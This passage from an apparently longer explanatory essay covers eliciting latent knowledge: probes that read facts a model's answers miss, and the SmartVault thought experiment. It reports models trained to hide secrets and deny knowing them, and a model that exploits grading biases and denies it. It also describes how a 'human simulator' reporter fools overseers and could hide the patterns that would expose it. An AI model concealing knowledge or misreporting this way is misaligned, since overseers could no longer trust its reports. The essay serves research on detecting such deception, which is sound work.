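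The follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), applies the same pair of ideas to how a model learns. Vafa and colleagues gave every state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a model on a few labelled examples, repeating this with many sets of labels. A model that relies on the state should give the same answer for inputs that share a state and often give different answers for inputs that don't.

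A transformer pretrained on Othello games gave matching answers for the same board 70% of the time, compared with 71% for one without that pretraining. Pretraining also made the model worse at distinguishing different boards, which fits the finding that these networks tend to group boards by their legal next moves.

In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict planetary orbits, which it did almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. In three of the five, the force didn't depend on distance. This is good evidence that the model didn't use Newton's law when learning the new task. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the result depends on the training procedure as well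 as on what the model's states encoded before it.

### What competence requires

Success at a wide enough range of tasks does imply that an agent has learned how its environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved this for environments that meet the following conditions:

- There are finitely many states and at least two actions.
- Every state is reachable from every other.
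- The probabilities of moving between states never change.
- The agent observes the state fully and follows a deterministic policy (a rule that picks its action from its goal and the history so far).

A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. An algorithm that only sets the agent goals and watches its choices can then compute an estimate P̂ with

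> |P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The algorithm offers the agent bets. Suppose that pushing a door opens it with probability 0.7. The agent must push it 100 times, but first it steps left or right. If it steps left, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it steps right, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. An optimal agent steps right for every k up to 69 and left from 70 onwards, so the k at which it switches reveals the probability.

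With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error bound for P = 0.7 is about 0.07. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound is about 0.005, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may never have learned that the event can happen. Tampering with a camera could easily be that rare. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover anything about the probabilities from the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate goals. In simulations, their method also worked fairly well on agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average.

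The theorem is consistent with the taxi results. Those models usually gave valid directions on ordinary journeys, but the detours showed that they were not competent at a wide range of goals. "World model" also means different things in the two cases. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that even a policy can count as containing such a model.

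Richens and colleagues say that their result doesn't show how the agent uses the model or support deeper claims about what the agent knows. But the result does support a limited claim of K-knowledge. If the local state is the weights, and the run set contains every environment in which an agent with those weights is competent, then the weights K-know each probability to within the error bound. This claim doesn't apply to the hidden state at any particular moment, and it depends on excluding environments in which the same weights would fail.

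*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't see the whole state. For random agents, δ must be below 1/2, because an agent that chose between bets by tossing a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The extension still requires goals that refer to the real state of the world, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without having learned the underlying world. This applies to the SmartVault, which chooses actions by how good the predicted video looks, so success at its task wouldn't imply that it had learned where the diamond is.

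### Knowledge that nobody acts on

Behavioural criteria can miss knowledge that never affects behaviour. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint (2021) considers defining knowledge as whatever produces effective, goal-directed action. This is one of several definitions that Flint tries and finds problems with in the sequence *The accumulation of knowledge*.

Flint's test is to move an agent suddenly into a different environment. Imagine a go-kart whose computer uses a camera to plan for an approaching right turn. If someone could swap the right turn for a left one at the last moment, the kart would perform worse than if it had been approaching a left turn all along. The drop in performance measures how much the kart had learned about the turn. A simpler kart that drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course would do equally well either way, so it had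 learned nothing about the turn. This remains true even if the simpler kart records everything on a hard drive. That is an advantage over mutual information, by which the recording kart would know more than the one that plans.

The size of the drop also depends on how quickly the agent adjusts. A kart that replanned faster would lose less after the swap, even if it had known just as much about the original turn.

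In Flint's own counterexample, a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map or sees a copy. No action depended on the map, so by this definition no knowledge accumulated. But anyone who had gone aboard could have seen an accurate map taking shape, and Flint finds it strange to deny that it was knowledge. ARC's definition of knowledge by use faces the same objection, since it would exclude an accurate representation that never affects a network's output.

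Two replies to the post suggest solutions. One, by the commenter johnswentworth, proposes treating information as a limit on choice. A medieval smith who can't tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat them the same way. A note that differs according to the iron would let the smith treat each kind differently. This notion of information is close to K-knowledge and depends on what an agent could do, whether or not the agent does it. On this view, the map gave the crew knowledge as soon as they could have steered by it.

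Charlie Steiner replies that we call the map knowledge because we expect people who might come across maps to be able to read them. To predict when we would call a map knowledge, one would need a model of who might read it. For a hidden state that no later layer uses, the possible readers include anyone with the weights and a suitable probe.

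## When hidden states and answers disagree

A probe can sometimes read the right answer from a hidden state even when the model answers wrongly. People often describe such a model as knowing more than it says, which is true of almost every network in the interpreted-systems sense of "know".

A model computes its answer from its hidden state, so anything K-known from the answer is also K-known from the hidden state. The reverse fails whenever the model gives the same answer in situations where its hidden states differ. For example, a YES or NO answer divides all possible prompts into two groups, while nearly every prompt produces a different hidden state.

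Even an untrained network's hidden states contain information that its answers don't. A claim that a model knows more than it says is therefore informative only if it is about a particular fact and a limited method of reading it, such as a linear probe. It also matters where the fact stops being readable between the hidden state and the answer, because that determines whether someone without access to the hidden states could recover it.

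### A model that always answers YES

Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES to all 1,200 of Villuri and colleagues' logic questions. Its accuracy was 50%, while a linear probe on its hidden states had an AUC of 0.96.

Villuri and colleagues also measured a stage between the two, the output margin m, which is the model's score for YES minus its score for NO. If limited to these two words, the model answers YES when m is positive and NO when m is negative. The margin is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state, with weights fixed by the network's output layer, so it is a linear probe that the network already contains.

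The margin had an AUC of 0.89 without any further training. Valid conclusions usually got higher margins than invalid ones, but all 1,200 margins were positive, so the model answered YES every time. The mean margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

Changing only the cutoff fixed most of this problem. Villuri and colleagues chose a new cutoff using 29 of the 30 logical structures in their data, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. The new cutoff was about 2.9 and raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Placing the cutoff at the median margin worked equally well, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid. Adding four worked examples to the prompt also brought accuracy to 81%. They moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and largely preserved the order of the trials.

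The probe's score of 0.96 partly reflects how the invalid conclusions were made. Most reversed a valid conclusion, for example by adding "not", and often sounded implausible on their own. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still reached 0.82. They also tested invalid conclusions that used the same words but swapped who did what. A probe scored 0.59 on these without the premises and 0.92 with them. The model does check some conclusions against their premises, but less of the probe's success depends on this than the overall score suggests.

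### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers carry no information about a fact, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three explanations.

| Diagnosis | AUC of the output margin | AUC of the probe | What should recover the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new cutoff, or a prompt that shifts the margins |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | A method that reads the hidden states |
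| Absent | Low | Low | Nothing, as far as these tests can tell |

Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated on the logic questions. The probe's AUC exceeded the margin's by 0.076, which Villuri and colleagues count as a small amount of concealment. This implies only that the model's output layer did not pick up everything a probe could, not that the model was hiding anything. The figure may somewhat overstate the concealment, since only the probe learned from labelled examples.

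A maze task served as a control. An ant starts at the origin and makes several moves, such as three units left and then two up, and the model must judge a statement about where the ant ends up. Every false position was the true endpoint of another trial, so the statement alone gave no clue, and a probe given only the statement scored exactly 0.500. The model again answered YES every time. With four to six moves, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, close enough to chance to diagnose the information as absent. The scores rose to 0.59 and 0.70 with two or three moves, which suggests that the model had partly worked out the position.

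This control shows that the method does not find hidden knowledge everywhere. But Villuri and colleagues' other name for this diagnosis, "undetected", is more accurate than "absent". The moves determine the ant's position, so the hidden states almost certainly K-know it, and a short program could calculate it from the moves.

A network may use information that a probe fails to detect. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes an experiment with function vectors, which researchers add to a model's hidden states to make it carry out a task. In 5 of 72 combinations of model and task, the vectors steered the output even though three decoders had failed to read the answer.

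### Larger models and other prompts

Most of the gap disappeared in larger models of the same family.

| Measurement on the logic questions | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of freely written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when choosing between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the output margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

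The 8B model's freely written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 answers contained neither YES nor NO. Someone comparing only the written answers with the probe might have concluded that the larger model had more hidden knowledge, when it had only failed to follow the answer format.

The probe still had a small advantage. The 4B model got 82 trials wrong, and a probe trained on other logical structures gave the right verdict on 63% of them. Villuri and colleagues tested no model above 8B, so we can't tell from their results whether the advantage persists in the much larger models now in use.

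They also varied the wording of the question, the answer words and the order of the options across five models. In 90 such configurations, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, while how well the margin ranked conclusions changed much less. A model can therefore seem to gain or lose knowledge when someone rephrases the question, even though its ranking has hardly changed.

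In another 30 configurations, the model had to answer with arbitrary letters, such as B for a valid conclusion and A for an invalid one. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked nearly every valid-invalid pair in the wrong order. Swapping the meanings of the two letters would fix this, but changing the cutoff would not. The three diagnoses don't cover this case, so it helps to check whether an AUC is far below 0.5 before concluding that a fact is missing from the output.

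### Recognising an answer the model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found a much larger gap. They define knowledge of a fact by how well a method of scoring possible answers ranks the correct ones above the incorrect ones:

> K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

One question in a study by Gekhman and colleagues was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The name is misleading because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Of six candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" counted as correct, so there were eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Scoring answers by how likely Gemma-2-9B was to generate them ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs. The researchers also asked the model whether each answer was correct and used the probability of "True" as the score,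 which ranked five pairs correctly. A linear probe on the hidden states ranked all eight correctly.

They repeated this for about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the true answer if the model had not produced it. The probe's training questions had no people or things in common with the test questions. The probe's average K exceeded that of the best output score by 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral-7B and 14% for Llama-3-8B, an average of 40%. In a smaller test, the gap for Qwen3-32B was 12.5%.

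These percentages are relative. If the best output score had a K of 0.50, a 40% gap would mean the probe had a K of 0.70. In relative terms, the gap Villuri and colleagues found was about 9% for their smallest model and 1% for their largest.

A single misplaced cutoff can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' gap, since adding the same amount to every answer's score would leave the ranking unchanged. But output scores can be biased in other ways. For example, the probability of generating "BMW" partly reflects how common that name is. Asking the model to judge each answer avoided some of this bias, and this choice of score accounts for most of the difference between Llama's small gap and the large gaps it would have had with the other output scores.

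Gekhman and colleagues count knowledge as hidden only if a score based on hidden states beats every possible score based on the output. They tested three output scores, none of which was trained on labelled answers as the probe was. A classifier trained on several output scores together would be a fairer comparison and might shrink the 40% gap, while a better method of reading the hidden states than their linear probe might widen it.

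For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The probe's training makes this result more convincing. Its correct examples were the model's own first choices and its incorrect ones were random samples, so a probe that had only learned to favour likely answers would have ranked these true answers low.

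However, the probe read hidden states computed after the model had been shown the question together with a candidate answer. The model generated its own wrong answer from a state computed without a candidate. The result therefore supports the claim that the weights allow the true answer to be recognised, but not the claim that the state behind the wrong answer already contained the true answer in readable form. Much of the accuracy gain also depended on someone supplying the true answer. Using the probe to choose among the model's own 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21% to 24%, compared with 32% when the true answer was always among the candidates.

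### Choosing a fair measure of the output

A gap can also come from measuring the output badly. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) trained linear models on hidden states to estimate economic statistics. With a few dozen labelled examples, these linear models often gave better estimates than the language models' written answers. But a written estimate is only one way to use a model's output, and the language models were given no labelled examples.

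The same problem weakens a larger claim by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*. Using 50 multiple-choice questions, they computed the average difference between the hidden states for correct and incorrect answers. They then scored answers to new questions by how far their hidden states lay in that direction. On a science test, this raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 48% to 80%. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 29% to 80%. They concluded that the models' internal signals of correctness were not reaching their outputs.

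The lower figures came from measuring the probability each model assigned to the words of each answer, without showing it the other options. This penalises a correct answer if its wording is unusual. The comparison used no other measure of the output, such as asking the model whether each answer is correct, which did better than generation probabilities throughout Gekhman and colleagues' tests. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from hidden knowledge and how much from a weak measure of the output.

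Another possible explanation for the gain on TruthfulQA is that the method learned from fifty labelled examples how that test tends to word its true answers. In three smaller models, a direction found from TruthfulQA's own questions improved accuracy on the test by 38 to 45 percentage points, while a direction found from science questions improved it by only 5 to 13.

Studies of whether hidden states can predict a model's mistakes find that much of the signal is already in the output. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), Carmichael found that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed an average of 60% of the probe signal across 14 models. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to a combination of output measures improved the AUC by 0.002 to 0.060, depending on the model and task. Villuri and colleagues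 found that when models had to write their own conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt. This may be because whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and the model need not represent that, whereas its decision to refuse must be encoded in the late hidden states that produce it.

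### Models trained to give wrong answers

When an ordinary model gives a wrong answer, it may simply lack the fact. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) avoided this uncertainty by training models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". They did this with eight models and twelve kinds of question.

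Mallen and colleagues trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. With Alice, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could have learned to read either. To find out which, they looked at cases where Alice's and Bob's answers differ. Probes on the middle layers mostly still gave the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes gave Bob's.

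In the hardest test, the probes were trained only on easy questions with Alice and tested on hard questions with Bob. The best method reached an AUC of 0.79 for the correct answer. A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87, so the best method closed about three quarters of the gap between those two scores.

One task was to judge whether one sentence implied or contradicted another. Bob's rule was to say "contradict" whenever the second sentence contained a word such as "not" or "never". The prompt gave the name first, so the model could have applied this rule without working out the correct answer. The best probe still closed 86% of the gap on this task, so the correct answer was decodable even though the model did not need it for its output.

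Mallen and colleagues also trained new probes with correct labels on the last layer's hidden states. These scored 0.862 with Bob, almost the same as with Alice (0.867), so the correct answer was still decodable where the earlier probes had often agreed with Bob. When a probe stops giving the right answer in a new setting, the hidden states may still contain that answer, and the probe may have started tracking something else.

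### Models trained to withhold a fact

Other researchers have trained models to use a fact while denying that they know it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one model to give advice suited to a woman, without being told the user's gender, and to deny knowing it. A second model gave hints about a secret word but would not name it, and a third followed coded instructions but would not reveal them. All three did well on tasks that required their secret, which is good evidence that they used it.

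A small language model then tried to guess each secret with the help of various tools. The most effective tools needed no access to hidden states. One was to begin the secret-keeping model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue. With tools of this kind, guesses were right more than 90% of the time for the user's gender and the coded instructions, but less often for the secret word. Applying that model's output layer to a middle hidden state to see which words scored highest also helped, but less.

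Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker results from hidden states by noting that a model can refuse a direct question without first retrieving its secret, so the hidden states may contain nothing for a tool to find then. The secret is still in the weights, and the model uses it when it gives hints or advice. Researchers looking for a withheld fact should therefore examine the model both when it refuses to discuss the fact and when it does a task that requires it.

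*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that this also depends on how a model learned to keep its secret. Some models kept giving hints without naming the word, while models trained more strictly refused much more often.

Artificial secrets can be unrealistically easy to find. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the models only on conversations related to their secrets. This biased the hidden states towards the secret and made the internal tools look much better at finding the secret word. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

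Some Chinese language models provide a more natural test because their developers trained them to avoid or misrepresent politically sensitive facts. Casademunt and Cywiński (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, got more truthful answers from such models by giving them examples in the prompt, omitting the usual chat formatting, or fine-tuning them on general examples of honesty. A censored model asked to judge its own answers detected falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did. The researchers could therefore get much of the withheld information from the models' output by changing how they asked for it.

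*Split Personality Training* instead adds a component that resembles ARC's reporter. The component is a set of extra weights that stay off while the model responds, then switch on and make the model review its own response. The paper tested this on a language model that other researchers had trained to exploit, and deny exploiting, invented biases in how its answers were graded, such as a preference for mentioning countries' populations.

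Without the extra weights, the model never reported exploiting the biases. With them, it detected 96.6% of the responses that exploited the biases and correctly identified 95.3% of the others as not doing so. An ordinary version of the same model, which had never learned the invented biases, detected only 46.1%, so the reviews drew on more than the text of the responses.

The information the reviewer used to detect the biases need not have been in the hidden states that produced the responses. In the best version, the extra weights were also active while the model reread the conversation, so they changed its hidden states. When the original hidden states were left unchanged, overall accuracy fell from 96% to between 85% and 87%. Even then, the information could have come from the model's own weights, which the reviewer ran on and which had acquired the biases in training. Giving the reviewer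 hidden states from the ordinary model reading the same response could help separate these explanations. If the reviewer still detected the biases, the information must have come from its weights.

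## Separating the fact from what people would believe

Researchers who plant a secret or a bias in a model know what a correct report would contain, so they can check a reporter's answers. The SmartVault's owner can't check answers about a well-hidden theft. They can train a reporter only on cases they understand, and in those cases the diamond is in the vault exactly when a person would think it is. On those cases, a reporter that tracks the diamond gives the same answers as one that tracks what people would believe, but only the first is useful when someone swaps the diamond for a good fake.

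### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues describe an obvious first attempt at training the reporter. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything it does and easily spot any tampering. People label where the diamond is in each case, and the reporter learns to match their labels from the predictor's internal states.

One possible result is a direct translator, which converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. People might think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor records what occupies each point in space. The translator finds the points the diamond occupies and checks which of those places they are in.

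Another possible result is a human simulator. It takes only the video and the action sequence from the predictor, then works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

| Case | Is the diamond in the vault? | Would a person think so? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft | No | No | No | No |
| Theft with a perfect fake | No | Yes | No | Yes |
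| Diamond safe, but the camera shows an empty pedestal | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The training data contains only the first two kinds of case, so both reporters get a perfect score. If people mislabel even a few cases, the simulator scores higher, because it reproduces their mistakes.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more general versions of both points, in which the evaluator does not have to be a person. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that meets the paper's standard of robust capability simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, a training method that does not favor some of these agents over others may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. The second result does not rule out methods that do favor some agents, and many proposed solutions try to do this.

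### What K-knowledge can separate

Suppose the run set contains all four kinds of case and the predictor's state is different in each. Then the predictor always K-knows both whether the diamond is there and what a person would think. Either reporter could be reading this state, so we can't tell from the predictor's K-knowledge which of the two facts an answer expresses.

It works better to take the reporter's answer as the local state. A direct translator answers yes in the first and last cases. The diamond is there in both, but a person would think so in only one, so the answer K-knows the fact about the diamond but not the fact about what a person would believe. The reverse is true for a human simulator. If the run set contains only the first two cases, K-knowledge doesn't distinguish the two reporters, because each one's answer K-knows both facts.

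The definition can therefore state exactly how the reporters differ. Finding out which kind one has requires a case where what happened differs from what people would believe, and someone who knows what happened. That could be the person who arranged the deception, and Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault and try to fool the others. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits the ninth, while an observer thinks of three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer would also report nothing wrong, so the operator's label would count against it.

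It does not count against a reporter that simulates a more careful observer who checks for all 100 flaws. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people the physics, but the labels would still depend on what somebody understands, and a reporter could learn to predict what that person would say. Explaining everything the predictor has learned could also take far more computation than training it did.

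### Who decides what counts as the diamond

K-knowledge depends on π, the analyst's rule for which propositions are true. For the bit-transmission protocol, this rule is easy to write because the bit is part of the sender's state. For "the diamond is in the vault", the analyst has to say which arrangements of matter make the sentence true, and the rule has to cover arrangements that would fool everyone watching. Until the analyst has done this, it doesn't make sense to ask whether the predictor K-knows that the diamond is there.

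The definition starts from a description of the world in human terms. The rule specifies which answers are correct in each possible situation. It doesn't provide a way to compute those answers from the predictor's state, which a reporter has to do.

Sometimes the human concept is too crude for the rule to give an obvious answer. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI whose model of the world contains viruses instead. If ten guests fall ill with flu after a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to report miasma, because something real produced the pattern that people use the word for. If someone had poisoned the guests, the AI should say that miasma was not the cause. They don't require a solution to settle borderline cases like this.

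### The Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues use John Conway's Game of Life to show why a training method that favours simple reporters could fail to produce a direct translator. The method relies on a direct translator being simpler than a simulator. This may seem likely, since a direct translator only looks up an answer that the predictor has already computed, while a simulator has to reproduce human reasoning.

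The Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. In an imagined world made of such a grid, the inhabitants can't see single cells, only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. From these totals they have learned to recognise several types of object. For example, an object of type D has size five and drifts diagonally, while one of type A has size four and stays still.

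The predictor has learned the rules and tracks the cells themselves. To answer a question about a D, the direct translator needs a definition of a D as a pattern of cells. It then adds up the probabilities the predictor assigns to all histories with this pattern at the right place and time. The human simulator computes the block totals for each history and applies the inhabitants' own rules about objects.

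The translator is short when the objects have only five cells. If they were enormous, the translator would have to store the state of every cell in each pattern, so its length and the time it needs to check for a match would grow in proportion to the size of the objects. The inhabitants' knowledge of how the objects behave would grow more slowly, since "drifts diagonally" is as short a description for a large object as for a small one. For large enough objects, the simulator could be both shorter and faster than the translator. This argument depends on the patterns having no short description of their own, and it shows only that such a case is possible.

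The same world shows how much π depends on the analyst's choices. A two-by-two square of live cells and a pattern of four live cells surrounding a single dead one both have size four and never change. If the inhabitants have only encountered the square, nothing in their experience settles whether the other pattern is also an A. The predictor's state distinguishes the two patterns perfectly, but the analyst has to decide what "A" means before asking whether the predictor K-knows that an A is present.

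### Interpretations that fit the answers

A logician could describe training a reporter as a search for a model of people's answers. In logic, a model of a set of sentences is a way of assigning things to words that makes all the sentences true. Here the things are patterns in the predictor's internal states. The intended assignment links "diamond" to whatever pattern tracks diamonds, but other assignments may make the same answers true.

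For example, suppose people label inputs to the network that counts the ones in three bits, marking 001 as odd and 000 and 011 as even. A reporter that reads the count could answer "odd" whenever the count is odd, or only when it is exactly one. Both rules match all three labels and differ only on the input 111.

Gödel's completeness theorem makes the worry more serious. It implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has a model, an interpretation that makes them all true. Logicians can build one by using the symbols themselves as the things the words refer to. A reporter with enough internal states might similarly construct an interpretation that fits whatever people would say. Its answers would all be true under that interpretation but no more useful than a human simulator's.

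Limiting the reporter's size and testing it on new labelled cases would rule out many of these interpretations, because an interpretation that justifies each answer separately needs a larger reporter and doesn't generalise. But a reporter that first predicts what people would say, and then fits an interpretation to that prediction, could stay within the size limit and still give the right answers on the new cases.

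One response is to change what the reporter learns from. Researchers who study the insides of networks would label what particular parts of the predictor represent, and the reporter would learn to extend their methods to other parts. They could also trace each part from its first appearance in training, since its history may help determine what it represents, just as "Neptune" names a certain planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846. The reporter would still copy any systematic mistakes these researchers made, but it would have to use the predictor's structure to do well. This method targets what the predictor represents, whether or not it is true, so it would elicit the predictor's beliefs rather than its K-knowledge.

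### Favouring the translator without more labels

Other proposals keep the same labels and add a reward or penalty that should favour the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) that drew 197 proposals. The organisers sorted most of them into families and gave a counterexample to each family they discussed.

Some proposals reward answers that vary with the predictor's state. If two cases produce the same video but the diamond is a fake in only one, a direct translator distinguishes them and a human simulator does not. However, a simulator could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the video. Its answers would then vary with the state without tracking what happened.

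A more demanding version rewards answers that help a second AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal values. A bad reporter could pass on that information through its choice of wording. If the trainers removed its control over wording, it could still encode the information in its answers to questions people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

Another family of approaches relies on continuity. Suppose a thief puts up a screen that shows the diamond in place, taking one second in the first attempt, half a second in the next, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two camera frames. The human simulator reports a theft in the first nine attempts but not in the tenth, although the ninth and tenth are almost identical. A penalty for abrupt changes in the answers would count against it, provided similar situations put the predictor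 in similar states. But a predictor might represent the world in sentences, where adding "not" changes the state only slightly but greatly changes what it describes.

Christiano and colleagues had also suggested looking for odd patterns across many answers. Suppose an innocent-looking action gives tampering a 49% chance of success, and the vault's defences have a 1% chance of stopping the thief. The diamond then looks safe in about half of the cases. In those cases, a person who doesn't understand the action would think tampering and a successful defence equally likely, and would rarely suspect both. A human simulator copies these beliefs, so across all cases it gives each event a probability of about 25%, but gives both together only 0.5%. If the events were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. A direct translator's answers show no such pattern.

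A bad reporter could estimate where people's expectations go wrong and adjust its answers to hide the pattern. It is unclear whether this would take less computation than translating honestly. Christiano and colleagues argue that it might, but they call their argument "very far from watertight". All these counterexamples describe networks that could exist. The Alignment Research Center wants a method that works in the worst case, so one counterexample is enough to reject a proposal, but it doesn't show how often the proposal would fail in practice.

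### Contrast-consistent search

The same problem arises in real language models, where researchers have tried to find a model's knowledge without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that truth has a structure few other features share. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and one of them must be.

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" It writes each question out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and runs the model on both. The hidden states differ partly because the last word differs, so CCS subtracts the average hidden state of all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and does the same for the "No" versions. It then trains a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻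 for "No". The probe has to minimise the average, over all questions, of

> [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The probe's answer is yes if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5. The formula does not determine whether a high value means true or false, so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result.

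CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own outputs scored 67.2% when corrected for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels scored 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the output accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS did not fall. The model may not have been imitating errors it could recognise, because examples with correct answers had a similar effect.

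### Why any feature will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the CCS formula does not single out truth. Any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters, gives a probe with the best possible score. If the probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the first term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the second is also zero because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe's answer to every question is then h.

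Real probes output values strictly between 0 and 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem to cover them. It uses a corrected second term, the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which treats values near 0 and near 1 alike. If a probe gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, its answer is yes and both terms are 0.01. Replacing each probability with 1 minus itself gives 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer to no but leaves both terms at 0.01. By choosing which questions to swap this way, one can turn any probe into one that gives any desired set of answers with exactly the same score.

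The theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but a linear probe on a particular model's hidden states may be unable to represent them, and training may not find them. Experiments therefore had to show which features CCS picks up in practice.

Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other label-free methods had done well on the original prompts, but with the added words their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance. The two other methods mostly separated the prompts by the added word. CCS did so perfectly in many of its 50 training runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values.

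The next experiment came closer to the human simulator. Each prompt included a sentence giving a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's actual sentiment. For a model further trained to follow instructions, Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat the opinion several times to get a similarly clear result. They also point out that the probes may not have been tracking Alice's beliefs at all, because checking whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the final word of the prompt would give the same answers.

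In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice, an anti-capitalist who always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company, but did not state any opinion about the text in question. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics. The two other methods mostly still gave the right answers.

Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have similar trouble even if they require more kinds of consistency. The beliefs of a political group or a famous person are also roughly consistent, and representing them helps a language model predict what that group or person writes. "A person would say this is true" satisfies the CCS formula just as well as "this is true" does.

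### Attempts since then

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the failure to an assumption in CCS. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, which is the final word. CCS then assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge, but in the experiments with Banana and Alice it was something else. Removing known distractions might help with added words, but removing "what a person would say" requires first telling it apart from the truth.

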